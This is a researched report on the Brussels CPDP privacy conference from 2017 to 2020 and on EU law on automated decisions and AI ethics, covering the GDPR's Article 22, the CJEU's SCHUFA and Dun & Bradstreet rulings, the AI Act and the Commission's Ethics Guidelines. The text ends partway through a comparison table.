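# The CPDP conference and the European debate on automated decisions and AI ethics, 2017–2020

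## What was CPDP, and which data-protection rules did its debates start from?

Computers, Privacy and Data Protection (CPDP) is an annual conference in Brussels where academics, regulators, companies and campaigners discuss privacy law. According to CPDP, it was founded in 2007 by research groups at Tilburg University in the Netherlands and at the University of Namur and the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB) in Belgium. Digital Watch's *Europe’s digital crossroads* (2026) reports about 150 panels at the May 2026 edition. Between 2017 and 2020, CPDP sessions covered computer systems that assess people or make decisions about them. The European Union then had a general law on personal data, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), but no law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed one, the AI Act, in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024. The earlier debates therefore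 started from data-protection law, and they raise the historical question of how much of their thinking reached the EU's later texts on AI.

### Founders, participants and programme

Paul De Hert, a legal scholar at VUB and Tilburg, directed the conference in these years, and the programme of CPDP (2021) also lists him as founder. The French computing institute Inria and the German Fraunhofer institute for innovation research joined the three universities later. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, describes itself as a founder and annual sponsor in *CPDP 2020 Conference “Data Protection and Artificial Intelligence”* (2019), but the organisers' history does not mention it as a founder.

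In January 2010 the conference drew 185 people on its first day, and ten years later more than 1,300 came, from 57 countries. It also attracted people from outside academia. For the 2019 edition, VUB announced two European Commissioners (Julian King and Věra Jourová), Apple's director for privacy and law-enforcement requests, and the head of the campaign group Privacy International.

Most panels began as outside proposals. In its call for panels for 2020, CPDP invited academic consortia, research projects, think tanks and other research organisations to submit ideas by 16 June 2019. A successful proposer became an "event partner", which meant paying €1,200 and covering the speakers' travel and lodging. Nonprofits that could not afford the fee could ask for help. The research project PANELFIT took part in this way. PANELFIT's *13th International Conference CPDP 2020* describes the project's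 panel on AI and informed consent, which a researcher from the project and VUB moderated. The organisers also ran panels of their own, and their programme committee made the final decision on all panels. A topic's place on the programme therefore shows that some organisation thought it worth paying for and that the committee agreed, but not that CPDP took a position.

Researchers could also take part through a separate call for papers. For 2020, CPDP asked for full papers of 6,000 to 8,000 words, in one track for experienced researchers and another for doctoral students and other junior researchers. Researchers whose papers passed review presented them in academic sessions. The papers then went through a second review for the conference's yearly book.

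| Dates | Theme | Sessions | Speakers | Registrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25–27 January 2017 | The Age of Intelligent Machines | 78 (panels, workshops and special sessions) | 383 | 1,024 |
| 24–26 January 2018 | The Internet of Bodies | 85 panels | 420 | 1,110 |
| 30 January–1 February 2019 | Data Protection and Democracy | 90 panels | 440 | 1,289 |
| 22–24 January 2020 | Data Protection and Artificial Intelligence | 84 panels | 400+ | 1,401 |

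These figures come from the organisers' own list of past CPDP editions, which was not carefully compiled. Its 2018 entry repeats the 2016 website statistics word for word, including a busiest day of "Wednesday 27 January", a date that fell on a Saturday in 2018. The panel and registration counts have no similar obvious errors. But the 2017 panel count includes workshops, so the rise from 78 to 85 may understate the growth in panels.

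AI was the theme of CPDP in both 2017 and 2020. The title of the 2017 edition does not mention it, but Lexgo's *Conference Computers, Privacy & Data Protection 2017* (2017) gives "Artificial Intelligence" as the overarching theme and lists algorithmic decision-making and the ethics of AI among the topics. By 2020 the organisers' questions were more pointed. In their call for panels, they asked whether the GDPR could solve every legal problem that AI raises, and how meaningful the concept of personal data remains when a system looks for hidden trends and affects large groups. They also suggested facial recognition and "Regulating AI" as topics.

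### The argument over sponsors

CPDP also took money from companies, and an invited speaker publicly withdrew over its sponsors for January 2016. Motherboard reported in October 2015 that they included Palantir, an American company whose data-analysis software the CIA and the US military used. The software developer and activist Aral Balkan, who had been invited to a plenary panel on "surveillance capitalism", explained the withdrawal in *Why I’m not speaking at CPDP*, an undated post that evidently concerns that edition. By then Google, Facebook and Microsoft were sponsors too. Balkan was willing to debate all of them on a panel, but objected that companies which profit from eroding privacy gain legitimacy by paying for a privacy conference. Balkan also suspected that sponsors influenced the content, and pointed to three sessions chaired by Microsoft or Facebook employees, including one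 built around research that Facebook had commissioned.

De Hert replied in private e-mails, which Balkan did not publish. Balkan, his opponent in the dispute, summed them up as a readiness to take anybody's money. The organisers' public answer is their funding policy. An older version, which seems to date from about 2017, capped any one sponsor at 7.5% of the conference's costs and private companies together at 49%. The largest sponsorship package cost €30,000. From 2016 the organisers promised to name the speakers who had sponsors and the sponsors who ran panels. They also reserved the right to refuse a sponsor whose main business conflicted with the conference's aims. The policy denies sponsors "any influence over the entire programme", but this wording leaves room for influence over a single panel, which was Balkan's complaint. To address that problem, the committee added a chair or moderator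 to each panel, except those of its academic "conference partners".

By September 2018, CPDP had "recently stopped accepting sponsorship from Palantir", according to DATACTIVE's *Why we won't be at APC 2018*. Six academics in Amsterdam and Cardiff issued that statement while boycotting a different conference over the same company. De Hert, writing for CPDP (2025), confirmed that the conference had ended arrangements with sponsors after "reference groups" raised concerns, but named no company. Neither text attributes these decisions to Balkan's protest.

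### What the GDPR required

The EU's legislators signed the GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), on 27 April 2016, but it did not apply until 25 May 2018, according to gdpr-info.eu, an online edition of the text. Speakers at the 2017 and 2018 conferences were therefore discussing rules that companies did not yet have to follow and no court had applied.

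The GDPR defines its basic terms in Chapter I, *General provisions*. Personal data means any information relating to a person, called the "data subject", who can be identified directly or indirectly, for instance from a name, an identification number or location data. The "controller" is the company, authority or other body that determines why and how to process the data. Profiling is automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate a person, in particular to analyse or predict things such as performance at work, economic situation, health, reliability or movements. A bank that calculates a credit score from an applicant's payment history is profiling the applicant. If it then refuses the loan, it has also taken a decision, and the GDPR has a special rule for some such decisions.

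Article 22(1) of the GDPR, in Chapter III, *Rights of the data subject*, gives a person "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing ...", if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The article would probably cover an online bank whose software rejects loan applicants with no human involvement. If a loan officer looks at the score and then decides, the article may not apply, because the decision may no longer be based "solely" on automated processing. The text does not specify how much the officer has to do.

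Paragraph 2 makes three exceptions. The right does not apply where:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and the controller;
- EU or national law authorises the decision and also lays down suitable safeguards; or
- the person has given explicit consent.

A controller that relies on contract or consent must provide safeguards, including at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express one's point of view and to contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision instead, that law must provide the safeguards, and Article 22 gives no minimum list for them. Even where an exception applies, paragraph 4 restricts decisions based on sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin. These decisions are allowed only if suitable safeguards are in place and either the person has explicitly consented or the processing serves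 a substantial public interest under law.

Article 22 does not contain the word "explanation". The closest provisions are Articles 13 to 15, which set out what a controller must tell people. All three require the controller, in the same words, to disclose the existence of automated decision-making of the Article 22 kind and, "at least in those cases", to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", together with the significance and the envisaged consequences for the person. They differ in timing. Under Article 13, the controller informs people when it collects data from them. Article 14 covers data from another source and generally allows up to a month, with exemptions where, for example, informing people would take disproportionate effort. Both duties will often fall due before any decision exists. Article 15 lets a person ask at any time, including after a refusal. A long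 dispute over a "right to explanation" centred on whether "the logic involved" then means the general workings of the system or the reasons for that one refusal.

The other duty that matters here falls on the controller before processing starts. Article 35 of the regulation requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) where processing, particularly with new technologies, is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. It makes the assessment compulsory in three cases:

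- systematic and extensive evaluation of people by automated means, if decisions with legal or similarly significant effects rest on it;
- large-scale use of sensitive data or criminal records; and
- large-scale, systematic monitoring of a publicly accessible area.

The first case resembles Article 22 but lacks the word "solely", so the bank with the loan officer may fall outside Article 22 and still have to carry out a DPIA. In the assessment, the controller describes the processing and its purposes, judges whether it is necessary and proportionate, assesses the risks to people and sets out measures against them. Where appropriate, the controller also asks the people concerned for their views. If the risk would be high without such measures, Article 36 requires the controller to consult the data-protection authority. If the authority thinks the plan unlawful, it has eight weeks to give advice,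 and six more if the case is complex. Article 35 does not require the controller to publish the result of the assessment.

Facial-recognition cameras in a public square could fall under both the second and the third case, since the GDPR treats facial images as biometric data when technical processing allows them to identify someone. But Article 2 excludes police work to investigate or prevent crime, leaving it to a separate directive of the same date (*GDPR recitals and articles*, 2017). The GDPR does not cover national security either.

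National authorities enforce these rules. Until May 2018, they coordinated through the Article 29 Working Party, named after an article of the older 1995 directive. The European Data Protection Board then replaced it. The Working Party's joint guidance on the law did not bind courts, but companies could use it to see how regulators were likely to interpret the text. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU institutions' own use of personal data and advises on new legislation. It delivered an opinion on the draft GDPR in March 2012, four years before the regulation was adopted.

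### The order of events

| Date | CPDP | EU law and policy |
|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | 27–29 January, "Invisibilities & Infrastructures" | The EDPS sets up an Ethics Advisory Group |
| April 2016 | | The EU adopts the GDPR |
| January 2017 | 25–27 January, "The Age of Intelligent Machines" | |
| January 2018 | 24–26 January, "The Internet of Bodies" | The Ethics Advisory Group reports |
| May 2018 | | The GDPR starts to apply; the Board replaces the Working Party |
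| June 2018 | | The Commission appoints its expert group on AI |
| January–February 2019 | 30 January–1 February, "Data Protection and Democracy" | |
| April 2019 | | The expert group publishes its non-binding Ethics Guidelines |
| January 2020 | 22–24 January, "Data Protection and Artificial Intelligence" | |
| February 2020 | | The Commission publishes its White Paper on AI, with options for a law |
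| January 2021 | 27–29 January, online, "Enforcing Rights in a Changing World" | |
| April 2021 | | The Commission proposes the AI Act |

The timing of the 2020 edition makes its influence hard to establish. Panel proposals closed two months after the Ethics Guidelines came out, so speakers could respond to them. The White Paper followed only about a month after the conference, so much of it must already have been drafted when the conference took place. If a January speech matches a paragraph in the February paper, the speaker could have anticipated the Commission, or both could have drawn on the same earlier texts.

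### What survives from the sessions

Printed programmes are the most reliable source for who organised what. The 2021 programme, for example, lists an organiser for every panel. But programmes only record plans, and a speaker may drop out or talk about something else. Officials' written speeches are better evidence of what was said, although speakers may depart from the text, and these speeches over-represent people with a press office.

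Video is the closest thing to a true record. The organisers uploaded "many" sessions from 2017 and 2018 and "most" from 2019 and 2020. They say they filmed the two later editions with the panellists' explicit permission, so the gaps may not be random, because a cautious official or company lawyer is more likely than a campaigner to refuse. One recording, listed in rcmediafreedom.eu's *CPDP 2019*, is of a 2019 panel on disruption of democracy that the UK's Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, chaired and an EDPS official moderated. Such a recording can show that regulators heard an argument, but establishing whether one of them used it in a draft requires drafts, minutes and the recollections of those involved.

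Participants' reports tend to come from people with a stake in the session. DataEthics' *CPDP 2017* (2017) presented as a key conclusion of the whole conference that laws are not enough and that innovation must be "ethically driven". DataEthics had taken part in the panel that its report then summarises. EPIC (2020) likewise began its account of that year's conference with the members of its own advisory board.

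The yearly books are a poor guide to what speakers said at the conference, although they look like proceedings. For the 2020 volume, CPDP's *Deadline extended* invited chapters from authors who had not presented, alongside the best papers from the academic track. Manuscripts were due on 27 April 2020 and then went through blind peer review. Hart Publishing released *Data Protection and Privacy, Volume 13* (2021) on 28 January 2021, a year after the conference. Its authors, unlike the speakers in January 2020, had time to read the White Paper and revise their work.

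## Does the GDPR restrict automated decisions and give a right to an explanation?

The GDPR does both, within limits. Lawyers disputed each point until the EU's highest court ruled on automated decisions in 2023 and on explanations in 2025. They argued mostly in journals and in comments on regulators' guidance, and to a lesser extent in CPDP panels and book chapters.

A refused loan illustrates the dispute. A credit agency's software calculates a low score for an applicant and sends it to a bank, where a clerk refuses the loan because of it. The applicant wants to know whether the agency and the bank were allowed to do this, and why the score was low.

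### Is the refusal an automated decision?

Article 22 applies only to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have a significant effect. The significant effect is the easiest of these conditions to establish. Recital 71, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the GDPR's articles, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The Article 29 Working Party also counted decisions about access to credit as significant in its guidelines on automated decisions, adopted in October 2017 and revised in February 2018.

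When a clerk is involved, it is harder to tell whether a decision is "solely" automated. According to the guidelines, a controller cannot escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. Someone with the authority and competence to change the decision must review it and consider all the relevant data. A clerk who reads the applicant's payslips and sometimes lends despite a low score meets this standard, but if the clerk sees only the score and must refuse everyone below 500, the refusal is still solely automated. The guidelines are less clear about a clerk who may overrule the score but almost never does. The campaign group Privacy International also argued in 2017, in its own publications rather than at CPDP, that human involvement must be meaningful, because otherwise a company could avoid the law by having an employee approve whatever the software produced.

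The agency can also argue that it made no decision, because it only calculated a score and the bank refused the loan. If the bank can then argue that its clerk made the decision, neither company may count as having taken an automated decision, even though the software determined the outcome. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the guidelines did not settle who is responsible when one company calculates the score and another acts on it.

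### A ban, or a right to invoke?

The Working Party read the "right not to be subject to" such decisions as a general ban, so a company needs one of the three exceptions before it starts making them. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership, an industry-funded think tank attached to an American law firm, objected in its December 2017 comments on the draft guidelines and wanted Article 22 to be a right that people have to invoke. Automated refusals would then be lawful until an applicant complained, which someone who had never heard of the agency would be unlikely to do.

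The wording of Article 22 supports reading it either as a right people must exercise or as a ban. The article uses the word "right" and is in the chapter on people's rights, next to the right to object, which a person must exercise. But recital 71 says automated decisions "should be allowed" in the listed cases, which makes little sense if they are allowed everywhere until someone objects. The Working Party also made the practical argument that a ban protects people who do nothing. This exchange took place in a regulators' consultation, not at CPDP.

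### Does the applicant have a right to know why?

The academic argument began in 2016 with a short paper for a machine-learning workshop, *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"*. In it, Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman of Oxford claimed that the GDPR would in effect create such a right. They thought an adequate explanation must at least relate a model's inputs to its predictions, so that someone could ask, for instance, whether the model is less likely to recommend a loan to a member of a minority.

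Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi, also at Oxford, replied in a law journal with *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017). They separated two things that an explanation might cover. One is how a system works in general: the agency weighs payment history and existing debts, and a low score usually leads to refusal. The other is why it produced one particular result: this applicant scored 480 because of two unpaid phone bills. In their view the GDPR guarantees only the general account. They had three main grounds:

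- Only recital 71 mentions "an explanation of the decision reached", and a recital helps to interpret the articles but creates no duties of its own. The European Parliament had put an explanation into the article itself in its draft, and the final text left it out.
- Companies usually owe the information in Articles 13 and 14 before there is any decision to explain.
- Article 15 lets people ask later, but uses the same words, including "envisaged consequences", which look forward to future decisions.

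Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered in the same journal with *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017). They argued that "meaningful" information has to be meaningful to the person who receives it, and so must at least enable that person to use their other rights, such as the right to contest the decision. They also doubted that the two kinds of explanation can be separated. An applicant who knows exactly how the system turns data into scores, and what data went in, can work out why the score was 480. This objection works well for a simple scorecard, but it is weaker for a model with thousands of variables, where any general description short enough to read will leave out what mattered in a particular case.

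In the journal article *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale questioned whether a right to an explanation would help anyone. They warned of a "transparency fallacy": most people lack the time, money and expertise to use an explanation. An applicant who learns that a postcode lowered their score can't easily find out whether the agency treats whole neighbourhoods unfairly. Edwards and Veale put more hope in duties that companies must meet before they use a system, including impact assessments and certification.

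### What CPDP added

*Data Protection and Privacy* (Leenes, Van Brakel and colleagues, 2017), the book of the 2017 conference, included a chapter on profiling by machine-learning systems, Kamarinou, Millard and Singh's *Machine Learning with Personal Data* (2017). The three had already circulated a working paper under the same title at Queen Mary University of London in 2016. In it, they examined Article 22 and the duty to describe "the logic involved", and asked whether machine learning might improve the fairness of decisions as well as endanger it. They suggested that in some settings people might one day appeal from a human to a machine, the reverse of what Article 22 provides. An applicant who suspected a clerk of prejudice, for example, could ask for a review by software. CPDP's book gave this existing argument a wider audience.

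CPDP scheduled a panel on accountability mechanisms for "algorithmic networks" for 26 January 2018, eleven days before the Working Party adopted the final text of its revised guidelines. Leiden University's *eLaw well represented at CPDP2018* announced the panel, which the university's law and technology centre organised through a research project, EuDEco, with Francien Dechesne as moderator. The announced speakers included two critics of automated decisions, Lorena Jaume-Palasí of AlgorithmWatch, a German group that investigates such decisions, and Frederike Kaltheuner of Privacy International. The others were Kyle Erickson of Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, and the Leiden researcher Karolina La Fors. The announcement doesn't show what they said or whether they discussed Article 22. According to its title, a second panel that afternoon was about whether to manage the transparency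 and accountability of algorithms "through source code", a question the EU court later touched on.

In *AI and the Right to Explanation* (2021), a chapter in the book of the 2020 conference, Tiago Cabral agreed with those who held that the GDPR already contained a right to explanation, and proposed three legal bases for it. Not every chapter began as a conference paper, so Cabral may not have presented this argument at the conference.

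### How the Court of Justice ruled on the score

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) points out. The case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA, was close to the example. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked the agency to disclose the data it held on her and erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

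The CJEU rejected this defence. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and held that the agency itself makes an automated decision if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused loans to consumers with low scores in almost all cases, which the CJEU accepted as a significant effect. The judges were also worried about the gap described above. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to tell the applicant about its logic, and the bank generally could not do so because it does not have that information.

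The Court also settled the dispute over the ban by holding that Article 22 lays down "a prohibition in principle", which applies whether or not the person invokes it. This ruling matches the Working Party's reading rather than that of the Centre for Information Policy Leadership.

The judges did not have to decide how much a clerk must do before a decision stops being "solely" automated, because they asked whether the *scoring* was automated, which nobody disputed. But the clerk's behaviour still matters indirectly. If the clerk in the example follows the score almost every time, the agency needs an exception under Article 22. If the clerk gives real weight to other evidence, the score may no longer determine the result, and Article 22 may then apply to neither the agency nor the bank. An agency can hardly know how each customer's clerks use its scores.

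The CJEU's ruling did not immediately make SCHUFA's scoring illegal, because the exception for decisions authorised by law could still apply. The CJEU left it to the administrative court in Wiesbaden to determine whether the German provision on scoring met that exception. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts, since the provision regulated the use of scores and not their calculation.

### How it ruled on explanations

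The applicant's other question, why the score was low, came before the CJEU in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The credit company then sent her information showing a very good credit standing, although the operator had apparently received the opposite result.

The CJEU held that Article 15 gives a person "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the decision-making mechanism worked and of the result it produced. The court reasoned that people could not effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it, which is close to Selbst and Powles's argument. Wachter and her co-authors were right that recital 71 is not binding by itself, but the court used it to interpret Article 15, which is binding, and did not limit that article to a general description of the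 system.

The agency must describe the procedure and principles that it "actually applied", so that the loan applicant can understand which personal data it used and how. Sending the formula or a detailed list of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. An expert appointed by the Viennese court had wanted the company to disclose its formula, the value it gave the customer for each factor, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers. The judges suggested that the national court could accept a simpler explanation, stating how far different data would have changed the result. For the loan applicant, this might be "with no unpaid bills, your score would have been 530". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell had proposed this type of explanation, called a counterfactual explanation, in 2017.

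An agency can no longer refuse access outright by invoking trade secrets. If it invokes them, it must show the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. The Court ruled out an Austrian provision that generally excluded access where it would compromise a business secret.

The CJEU cited the Working Party's guidelines in two judgments, including their advice to find simple ways of giving the reasons for a decision. Neither judgment cites a CPDP panel or chapter, but this is little evidence about CPDP's influence because the Court rarely cites scholarship of any kind.

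The case also gives some support to Edwards and Veale. An Austrian court ruled in the customer's favour in October 2019 and the ruling became final, but the city authority responsible for enforcing it refused to act. More than five years later she was still litigating over what the company had to tell her, which few people would do over a phone contract.

### What the AI Act changes for the applicant

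The AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Two of its articles resemble parts of the GDPR. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 14 will require providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to the tendency to trust its output too much, and disregard or override a result. Article 86 lets a person ask for an explanation of a decision that an organisation took on the basis of a high-risk system's output.

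| Provision | When it applies | Who must act | What the applicant gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Solely automated decision with a significant effect | The controller (after SCHUFA, often the agency) | A ban with exceptions, human intervention in some cases, and an explanation |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Any high-risk system, whoever takes the final decision | Mainly the company that supplies the system | No personal right, but a system that staff can override |
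| AI Act, Article 86 | Decision based on a high-risk system's output, with a significant effect that the person considers harmful to health, safety or fundamental rights | The organisation that uses the system and takes the decision | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

Guillermo Lazcoz and Paul De Hert, CPDP's director, compared the GDPR with the proposed AI Act in a journal article, *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems* (2023). They see human involvement in both laws as a way to stop organisations from handing responsibility to their systems. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a person whose loan application is refused automatically can demand human intervention if the bank relies on contract or consent. Article 14 of the proposed AI Act applies earlier, to the design of the system before anyone applies for a loan,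 and does not forbid a bank to refuse loans automatically.

Article 86 does not contain the word "solely", so the right applies even when a person carefully reviews the decision. This is its main advantage over the GDPR, although Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. It could still reproduce the problem in SCHUFA, because the duty to explain falls on the "deployer", the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. A bank that only buys a finished score may argue that the agency is the deployer, and the agency may answer that it did not refuse the loan. No court has settled this yet.

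### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The new text would have dropped the reference to a "right" and listed the cases in which automated decisions are allowed. It would also have loosened the contract exception. The Working Party's view is that an automated decision is not "necessary" for a contract if an effective and less intrusive method exists. Under the Commission's wording, a bank could rely on the exception even if a human could have taken the same decision.

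Governments resisted the amendment. In March 2026, European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, analysed a draft that was apparently the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that the draft deleted the amendment and left Article 22 unchanged. EDRi welcomed this and urged negotiators not to reopen the article.

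Later drafts could have reversed the deletion. According to EDRi, the first draft also removed a recital on scientific research, but a reworked version appears in the June draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Member states agreed their final position on 21 October 2026, as the Council announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* describes changes on AI training, biometric data and cookies, but mentions none to Article 22. This suggests, but does not prove, that the governments still want to keep the article unchanged.

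According to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and the two sides can negotiate only after that. Until they agree on a change, the 2016 wording and the Court's interpretation of it remain in force.

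## How did data-protection officials take up AI ethics, and what reached the EU's Ethics Guidelines?

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) began an ethics project in 2015 and used CPDP to launch it and present its results. A separate body, the European Commission's expert group on AI, published the Ethics Guidelines in April 2019. Most of the Guidelines' seven requirements have a counterpart in the GDPR or in a report the EDPS had commissioned, and the philosopher Luciano Floridi sat on both the expert group and the group that wrote that report. But the best-documented influences on the Guidelines are a statement by the Commission's own ethics advisers and a set of principles from medical ethics.

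### Buttarelli's project at CPDP

Giovanni Buttarelli, EDPS from 2014 until his death in August 2019, called for a "new digital ethics" in an opinion of September 2015. On 28 January 2016 he told CPDP that he had set up an Ethics Advisory Group the day before. It would examine how human rights relate to technology, markets and business models. Its six members would work unpaid and independently (EDPS, 2016). Besides Floridi, they were the political theorist J. Peter Burgess, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, the data consultant Aurélie Pols, the legal scholar Antoinette Rouvroy and the ethicist Jeroen van den Hoven. Burgess had a post at VUB and Rouvroy one at Namur, two of the universities that founded CPDP.

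The EDPS expected a full draft by January 2017. That month the group appeared on a CPDP panel called "Ethics in the Digital Era", and DataEthics reported that the group was working on two reports. The final report came out on 25 January 2018, and members of the group discussed it at CPDP the same day.

Buttarelli (2018) introduced that discussion in *Values and Shifts in the Digital Age*, counting 11 panels at the conference that explicitly addressed ethical questions. He recalled "sceptical looks" from data-protection colleagues two years earlier, and admitted that ethics was still not a priority for most authorities and companies. He accepted that the GDPR has its own ethics, found in its ideas of accountability and fairness. But he thought the law was reactive, because it aims to prevent harm to individuals and offers no plan for society. In his view, companies could comply with it while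 their predictive algorithms kept reinforcing inequality and exclusion. He wanted a simple maxim, "a sort of digital Hippocratic Oath", and said he was not trying to add rules to the GDPR.

In October 2018 the EDPS took the project beyond CPDP, hosting the world's privacy commissioners in Brussels for a conference on ethics. The commissioners adopted a declaration on ethics and data protection in AI. They also formed a working group, which the EDPS co-chaired with the French and Hong Kong authorities, according to the Global Privacy Assembly's *WG on Ethics and Data protection in AI Activity report 41st ICDPPC* (2019).

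### What the Advisory Group argued

Burgess, Floridi, Pols and van den Hoven wrote the EDPS Ethics Advisory Group's *Towards a digital ethics* (2018), with advice from Lanier and Rouvroy. They began by observing that people are not identical to their data, however precisely a company can model them. They then described seven social shifts, including one from a "risk society" to a "scored society". For example, an insurer that knows little about its customers has to pool their risks, so those who claim little help pay for those who claim a lot. With detailed data, it can charge each person for their own predicted costs, which weakens the solidarity that insurance depends on. Another shift was from punishing crimes to predicting them, with police acting on forecasts about people who have done nothing yet.

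The group thought these changes put eight European values under pressure: dignity, freedom, autonomy, solidarity, equality, democracy, justice and trust. It ended with five "directions", which were more warnings than instructions. One was that profiling creates new forms of discrimination, and another was that automated political persuasion may be incompatible with democracy. The group also rejected the idea that people should own and sell their data. It argued that if some people sell, others may have to do the same or lose out, and that "my data" is more like "my hands" than "my car".

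Its main argument about the GDPR was that some of the law's principles conflict with how big-data analysis works. The GDPR requires a controller to specify a purpose before collecting data and to collect only what that purpose needs. But analysts often search large data sets for patterns nobody expected, so the purpose may become clear only after the analysis.

The group's advice is hard to apply. Its members asked what it means to make ethical claims in a digital age rather than setting standards of conduct, and they deliberately avoided an "ethical checklist". A bank could read the report without learning what to change in its credit scoring. The group was also inconsistent about whether its work supplements the law. It denied this in the preface but later described ethical reflection as a means to "fill critical gaps in existing legal regulations".

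### Other ethics panels, 2017 and 2019

According to DataEthics, Burgess argued at CPDP 2017 that data and algorithms will always be biased, and that ethics has to determine how much bias is acceptable. On the same panel, Jane Horvath, Apple's head of privacy, said the company protected privacy because it was right, not because the law required it. In a session on AI and health, Floridi concluded that AI needs a watchdog, which goes further than any of the Advisory Group's five directions. Joe Cannataci, the UN's special rapporteur on privacy, asked whether engineers can build data protection into a system that develops by accumulating data. A researcher from the Alan Turing Institute told the conference that the GDPR contains no right to explanation, the position the Oxford lawyers were then defending in print.

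For the 2019 conference, Maastricht University organised a panel on "fairness by design" in research, with Pols among the speakers. According to its published description, the panel was to consider how researchers could build fairness into automated decisions while following the GDPR's special rules for research. Another panel that year was about who should govern AI, including whether existing bodies were sufficient or Europe needed new ones, according to Stibbe's *Erik Valgaeren moderates a panel on AI Governance during the annual CPDP*. Neither announcement includes what the speakers said.

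### How the expert group worked

The Commission presented its AI strategy in April 2018 and appointed the High-Level Expert Group on AI in June. It asked the group to write ethics guidelines for people who build or use AI, and to make recommendations to governments on policy and investment. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) is an insider's account, since Nathalie Smuha had coordinated the group at the Commission. The group's 52 members included academics, company representatives, trade unionists and consumer advocates. They met nine times before delivering the Guidelines and had to agree by consensus. Members could refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion, but none did.

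They had six months to write a first draft and three more to finish the final version, a timetable that some of them criticised. They argued until the last hour of the last meeting about whether to include the risks of artificial general intelligence, a machine that could learn any intellectual task a human can. The disagreement on this point was often not between industry and its critics.

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* appeared on 18 December 2018. The Commission first invited comments until 18 January 2019, but extended the deadline to 1 February after many requests (European Commission, *Stakeholder Consultation on Draft AI Ethics Guidelines*, 2018). The consultation therefore stayed open until the last day of CPDP 2019.

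At least one speaker discussed the draft there. On 30 January Karolina Mojzesowicz, deputy head of the Commission's data-protection unit, told the conference that the Commission was considering whether AI needed additional legislation. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *EU considers legislating for Artificial Intelligence*, her reason was that the GDPR covers only personal data, while AI also affects freedom of expression and non-discrimination. The article also reports that member states wanted the draft to be more practical. In this case the information went from the Commission to CPDP's audience. Listeners had two days left to respond formally, although the experts met three more times before finishing the text.

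### From the draft to the final Guidelines

More than 500 people and organisations commented on the draft. The final version, summarised in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), requires trustworthy AI to be lawful, ethical and robust. The draft had combined the first two. Some commenters feared that this blurred the difference between legal duties and voluntary ones, so the experts set up a small legal task force to separate them. For example, a lender's software could comply with every law and still be unethical if it steered desperate borrowers to the most expensive loan. It could also be lawful and well meant but not robust if nobody had tested it on people with no credit history.

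The final Guidelines are based on four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability (roughly, that people can understand how a system works and who answers for it). The draft had a fifth, beneficence (doing good). The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American campaign group, warned in its comments on the draft that companies and civil society disagree widely about which technologies benefit society. The experts were also divided over this principle, so the objection may have reinforced existing doubts.

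These principles come more from medical ethics than from data protection. In 1979, Tom Beauchamp and James Childress made autonomy, non-maleficence, beneficence and justice the four standard principles of medical ethics. A few weeks before the draft, Floridi and colleagues published the AI4People framework, which added explicability to these four. The draft used the same five.

### The seven requirements compared

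The experts used the principles to derive seven requirements that are more concrete. The comparison below shows how closely each requirement resembles the GDPR and the Advisory Group's report.

| Requirement | In the GDPR | In the Advisory Group's report | What the Guidelines add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Partial match: human intervention in some solely automated decisions | Match: autonomy, and a warning against replacing human judgement | Oversight of AI systems in general |
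| Technical robustness and safety | Partial match: security of personal data | Weak match: trust that a technology will function | Fallback plans, reliability and reproducible results |
| Privacy and data governance | Close match | Close match: personal data as part of the person | Quality and integrity of data in general |
| Transparency | Partial match: "the logic involved" in automated decisions | Match: people must be able to contest scores | Traceability, and telling people that they are dealing with AI |
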